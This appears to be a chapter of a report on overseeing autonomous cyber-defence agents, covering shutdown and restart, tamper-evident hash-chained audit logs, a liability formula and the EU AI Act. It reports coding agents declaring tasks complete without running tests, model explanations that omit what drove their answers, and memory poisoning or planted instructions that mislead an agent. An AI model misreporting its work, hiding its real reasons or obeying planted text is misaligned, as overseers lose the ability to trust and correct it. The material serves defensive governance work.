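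Vallabhaneni and colleagues say SENTINEL-RL's kill switch returns the system to rule-based monitoring in under a minute, but they report no test of it. Monitoring alone would leave every containment step to people, which may be acceptable with a full team on shift but is risky at 3 a.m. with one analyst on call.

The reduced set seems the best default for most organisations, with full shutdown available if the fallback also misbehaves. The fallback needs its own credentials and, where possible, its own source of data, because it would repeat the agent's mistakes if both relied on the same faulty sensor. Existing isolations should stay in place until an analyst has checked them, since lifting them all at once could reconnect a compromised machine along with the healthy ones.

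Restarting the agent should be harder than stopping it. One analyst should be able to halt it on suspicion, because the fallback keeps running even if the halt was a mistake. Two people should approve the restart after finding the cause and rehearsing the rollback again, and the agent should only give advice at first.

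## Records that let others audit a decision

Before two people approve restarting an agent that isolated a healthy server, they need to find out why it did so. A customer who lost money, an insurer or a regulator may also want to check the explanation without relying on the people who built or ran the agent. They can do this only if the system recorded the decision as it happened and stored the record where neither the agent nor an intruder could change it.

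### What each layer can prove

| Layer | What it should record | What an auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Observations, model version, candidate actions, confidence | What information reached the agent, which responses it listed and how confident it was | Whether the information was true |
| Governance | Rule version, verdict, context used | Whether the rules in force allowed the action, and which facts the layer checked | Whether the rules were sensible |
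| Oversight | Who saw what, when, and how they responded | That a named analyst opened a request at 02:16 and approved it 40 seconds later | Whether she understood it |

In the migration incident, these records would quickly explain the mistake. The decision layer's log would show thousands of renamed files and no notice of a planned change. The governance layer's log would show that the rules allowed isolation and that nothing had triggered a check of the change calendar. If that log held only the verdict "allow", an auditor could not tell whether the layer had never checked the calendar or had found it empty.

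The log also needs to record requests separately from results. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) studied 45 working sessions of coding agents on one developer's computer and found that 40 of the 3,548 file edits the agents requested never succeeded. A SOC that logged only the agent's commands might list a server as isolated when the network switch had rejected the command.

An agent's report that it has finished is also weak evidence. In the same sessions, agents marked 322 tasks complete after editing files, and in 58% of those cases no test ran between the edits and the report. The rate may differ for agents that defend networks, but an entry that reads "service restored" should still come from a successful test order rather than from the agent.

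### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

An agent built on a language model can record its reasons, for example that it isolated a server because mass file renaming indicates ransomware. The log proves that the model wrote this explanation, but no layer's log proves that the renaming caused the decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The explanations that left out the hint were longer on average, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily complete.

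Both models date from early 2025, and answering test questions is very different from containing an attack, so the percentages may be a poor guide to how a current cyber-defence agent would behave. Still, the experiment shows that a fluent explanation can omit the factor that determined the model's answer. In a SOC, the omitted factor might be an instruction that an attacker planted in a log field.

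Rerunning the decision gives better evidence. If the log holds the exact input, the model version and its settings, an auditor can remove the renamed files from the input and see whether the choice changes. If the model isolates the server in 97 of 100 runs with the renamed files and in 4 of 100 without them, the renaming clearly mattered, whatever reasons the model gave. Rerunning also works for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which gives no reasons.

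An auditor cannot do this if an outside company runs the model and has withdrawn the old version. An organisation that relies on such a model should make the supplier agree to keep each version available for as long as the logs are kept.

### A hash chain with three entries

A log is tamper-evident if later changes to it can be detected. The usual method relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from data. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns an input of any practical size into 256 bits. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

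Khan and K S calculate each entry's hash from the previous entry's hash and the new entry's content:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the entry before it, and ‖ joins the two end to end. Each entry stores its own hash and the previous entry's hash. The migration incident might produce these three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

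| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:14:07: alert, 4,000 files renamed | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:14:08: isolation allowed under rules version 12, change calendar not checked | 7c1e | b90a |
| 3 | 02:14:09: server isolated | b90a | 42f6 |

Suppose an administrator wants to hide the missing check and changes entry 2 to read "change calendar checked". An auditor who recalculates the hash of that entry gets 15d3 instead of b90a. If the administrator also replaces the stored hash with 15d3, it no longer matches the previous hash recorded in entry 3, which is still b90a. Correcting entry 3 changes that entry's hash, perhaps from 42f6 to a8c7, so the administrator would have to recalculate every later entry in the same way.

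A hash chain takes little computing time to write and check. Khan and K S wrote a chain of 42,398 entries in about half a second on one laptop core and checked it in a third of a second. The check detected a change to one entry in the middle, but it would have missed the change if someone had also recalculated every later hash, because the chain would have been consistent again.

### Why the chain needs outside help

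An outside checkpoint makes it possible to detect when someone has rewritten the whole log. At regular intervals, the system sends the latest hash and the number of entries to someone the administrators do not control, such as an external auditor. If the auditor has recorded "3 entries, 42f6" and the third entry's hash is now a8c7, somebody has rewritten the log.

The checkpoint also reveals truncation, the deletion of entries from the end. If entry 3 is deleted, the first two entries still form a valid chain, but the auditor knows there should be a third.

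Entries added since the last checkpoint have no such protection. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, an intruder could erase up to ten minutes of entries, which is longer than the agent took to isolate the server. It makes sense to send an extra checkpoint whenever the agent isolates an important system.

A checkpoint can show that entries are missing but cannot restore them. To recover them, an organisation needs a copy in write-once storage, where data cannot be changed or deleted until a set period has passed. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* recommends such storage for its audit log, which records every tool call with its arguments, result, time and the agent responsible. The prototype instead used append-only files on the local machine and forced each entry to disk. This protects entries if the machine crashes, but someone with full control of the machine could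 presumably still replace the files.

The same paper found weaker log protection in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. The version available in March 2026 kept its logs in an ordinary directory, where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete them. A hash chain stored there would have helped little, because the agent could have rewritten the whole chain. The finding is based on reading the source code and is not evidence that anyone has tampered with the logs.

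For high-impact agents, Kang and colleagues recommend a one-way channel to the log, such as a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. A compromised agent could still send new entries but could not reach the old ones. The drawback is that the channel cannot carry a request to resend a lost message. However, a missing entry breaks the hash chain, which reveals the gap.

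False input is harder to deal with, because a false entry still gets a valid hash. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* gives the example of an attacker who plants the statement "host A is already isolated" in an agent's memory, so that the agent keeps suppressing genuine alerts. A log that recorded only the agent's beliefs would preserve this false statement. In another of the paper's examples, an agent reads logs from a compromised source that hides the signs of an intrusion.

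Sensors and network switches should send their own records through the one-way channel before the agent handles them. An auditor could then see from the switch's records that host A was still connected. If the attacker controls the switch as well, the auditor needs another source, such as a neighbouring machine that exchanged traffic with host A.

### Auditing the migration incident

SecODD uses such records to work out what went wrong and who could have prevented it. The audit begins with evidence completeness, the share of the required records that investigators can obtain. Kang and colleagues set the default pass mark at 95% and list nine kinds of record:

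- input alerts
- signals about the context
- model and policy versions
- confidence scores
- candidate actions
- executed commands
- human overrides
- the state of software updates
- identifiers from an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the models, prompts, plugins and playbooks that make up the agent

Whether an incident passes depends on whether the auditor counts kinds of record or individual records. If one of the nine kinds is missing, completeness is 89% and the incident fails. But if the auditor counts 200 individual records, the incident still passes with ten missing, even if one of them is the change calendar. A better rule would require a few specific records for each playbook, whatever the overall percentage.

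The migration incident passes this test in the paper, although the same review criticises how the infrastructure provider delivered logs. Both findings can be right only if few records were missing.

The auditor next looks at each organisation's role, authority, duties and evidence. The organisation using the agent can halt it and must keep the Security ODD up to date, with dated versions as proof. The vendor can withdraw a faulty playbook. It must test the agent within its declared limits and disclose known weaknesses, with test reports as evidence. An outside firm that monitors the network must preserve its data and produce records of what it escalated.

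Kang and colleagues conclude that the organisation had failed to keep the agent informed of planned changes. They also attribute part of the problem to the supplier, because the agent was sensitive to drift in its data, and part to the infrastructure provider's logs. Dividing responsibility like this is sensible, but each party supplies the evidence about itself, so a vendor has a reason to withhold an embarrassing test report. The parties should therefore deposit their evidence in the protected log when they create it, rather than hand it over after an incident.

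The due-care status mentioned earlier depends on seven conditions, which the paper together calls a "safe harbour". In law, this term usually means protection from liability for anyone who meets certain conditions. Kang and colleagues' version gives no automatic immunity and only organises the evidence of due care. The last column applies the conditions to the migration incident.

| Condition | Evidence | Migration incident |
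|---|---|---|
| Declared Security ODD | Dated limits and a list of forbidden actions | Met on paper, but the limits omitted the migration |
| Human control of high-impact actions | Advance authorisations and reviews | Depends on how the auditor classifies the account freeze |
| Independent evaluation | Results from simulated attacks and shadow mode | Doubtful, given the criticism of the supplier |
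| Tamper-evident log | Inputs, versions, scores, commands and overrides | Met |
| Prompt safety updates | Installation dates and vendor deadlines | No sign of a late update |
| Working override and rollback | Records of regular rehearsals | Met |
| Incident reports | Reports after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days | No information |

The first condition is too easy to meet because an organisation can declare a Security ODD that leaves out something as ordinary as a file migration. An independent reviewer should judge whether the declared limits suit the network.

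### The accountability formula

Kang and colleagues combine the findings into a score for how much accountability falls on the organisation that deployed the agent:

L = α × (outside domain) + β × (1 − P_int) + γ × (condition violated)

"Outside domain" is 1 if the action fell outside the Security ODD and 0 otherwise. P_int is the probability that a qualified person could have intervened in time. "Condition violated" is 1 if the organisation materially failed any of the seven conditions and 0 otherwise. The paper gives no values for the weights α, β and γ.

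With illustrative weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a P_int of 0.9 and no violated condition, the migration incident scores:

L = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.2 × 0 = 0.53

Nearly all of this comes from the missing migration window. If the auditor treats freezing the service account as an unauthorised high-impact action, the second condition fails and L rises to 0.73.

Kang and colleagues emphasise that L does not measure damages. The formula has no term for harm, so an agent that wrongly disconnects a spare laptop for five minutes can get the same score as one that takes a hospital's website offline for a day. A court could not multiply a customer's losses by 0.53 to decide what the organisation owes. L also does not give the shares of the vendor and the other parties, which auditors have to work out from the evidence.

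The weights need justification because they can change the result. If α were 0.2 and γ were 0.5, the same facts would give 0.23. Kang and colleagues want each sector to calibrate the weights with data from shadow mode, override drills and real incidents. This data can improve the estimate of P_int, but it cannot show whether exceeding the declared limits is worse than having nobody available to intervene. That is a judgement about responsibility, so a regulator or industry body should make it openly, before an incident.

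The formula also gives organisations an incentive to declare a very broad Security ODD. If the ODD permitted isolation during migrations, the same mistake would fall inside the domain, and L would drop from 0.53 to 0.03 even though customers had lost the same service. The score is safe to use only if someone outside the organisation has approved the ODD's limits.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the product once it is on the market and supervise its operation. Article 12 does not mention hash chains or stated reasons.

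Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limitations, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. A screen that shows an alert but offers no way to intervene would not meet this requirement.

Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, so companies still have no official standard for logging.

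Most cyber-defence agents in ordinary offices will probably fall outside these duties. The Act covers AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure, but one of its recitals excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* says that a system that watches an energy grid's communication network and alerts security staff is not high-risk, partly because it is separate from the systems that control the physical grid. Software that looks for anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns can be high-risk.

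An agent that can disconnect a substation falls between these examples, because its purpose is cybersecurity but its mistakes could cut off a hospital's electricity. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. That definition could well include such an agent, since a recital helps to interpret the law but cannot override its articles.

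The Commission's draft guidelines do not settle the question. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that they separate safety components from cybersecurity components, but that a system outside the infrastructure category can still be high-risk as part of a regulated product. The guidelines are not binding, as Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes, and they date from May, before the EU adopted the amended definition. A company whose agent can switch physical equipment would be wise to assume the duties will apply.

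A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Replacing an agent's language model might count as a significant change. The Act also excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, such as the NATO agent.

Where the duties do apply, a log of technical events may not satisfy them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and error messages is not enough, because many serious failures come from poor supervision or confusion over who was responsible. No regulator has yet had to apply Article 12, so the legal argument is untested. The practical point is sound, since such a log of the migration incident could show that no one intervened but not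 whether anyone was supposed to be watching.

Organisations must also decide how long to keep their logs. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished company compliance summary, gives six months as the Act's minimum for organisations using a high-risk system. If an intruder went unnoticed for eight months, the records of the break-in could already be gone.

### What detailed logs cost

Storage is the smallest burden of keeping these records. Khan and K S reduced 76 megabytes of raw session records, covering about five months of one developer's work, to a 15-megabyte chain. At the speed they measured, one laptop core could check a billion entries in just over two hours.

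A bigger problem is that the logs can contain secrets. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords, keys or tokens in the raw records of 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 44 of the 1,326 affected records were messages from the developer. The others were the agents' own messages and the commands they sent to software tools, so warning staff not to type passwords would have prevented few of them.

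A SOC's logs would be even more useful to an intruder. Besides credentials, they reveal which machines matter, what the agent fails to detect and how confident it has to be before it acts. An attacker who can read them can plan an intrusion that stays just below the agent's thresholds. Read access to the logs therefore needs to be protected as strongly as write access.

Khan and K S remove sensitive material before it reaches the log. Their software keeps only approved fields, replaces anything that looks like a credential, and leaves out prompts, messages and tool outputs. The same search found no credentials in the resulting chain. This is the right order because nobody can remove a password from write-once storage.

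An auditor may need the material left out of the log. If an attacker hijacked the agent with an instruction hidden in an email, a log without the email could show that the agent behaved strangely but not why. A SOC could keep the full text in a separate encrypted store that opens only when two people agree, and put only its hash in the log's hash chain. The auditor could then confirm that nobody had altered the email, and the organisation could delete it on schedule without breaking the chain.

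The hash itself can reveal personal data. Someone could hash every name in the staff directory and look for a match to find out which employee an entry concerns. Adding a secret random value to each name before hashing it prevents this, as long as the organisation stores the value elsewhere and deletes it when it deletes the name.

By recording decisions, the oversight layer also monitors the analysts. An auditor benefits from knowing that someone approved a lockout after four seconds, but a manager could use the same data to rank staff by speed. Analysts who expect this might rush their decisions, or leave a request open for a minute without reading it so that the log looks better. An organisation can reduce the problem by using approval times only to investigate incidents and test the approval process, and by telling analysts so in writing.
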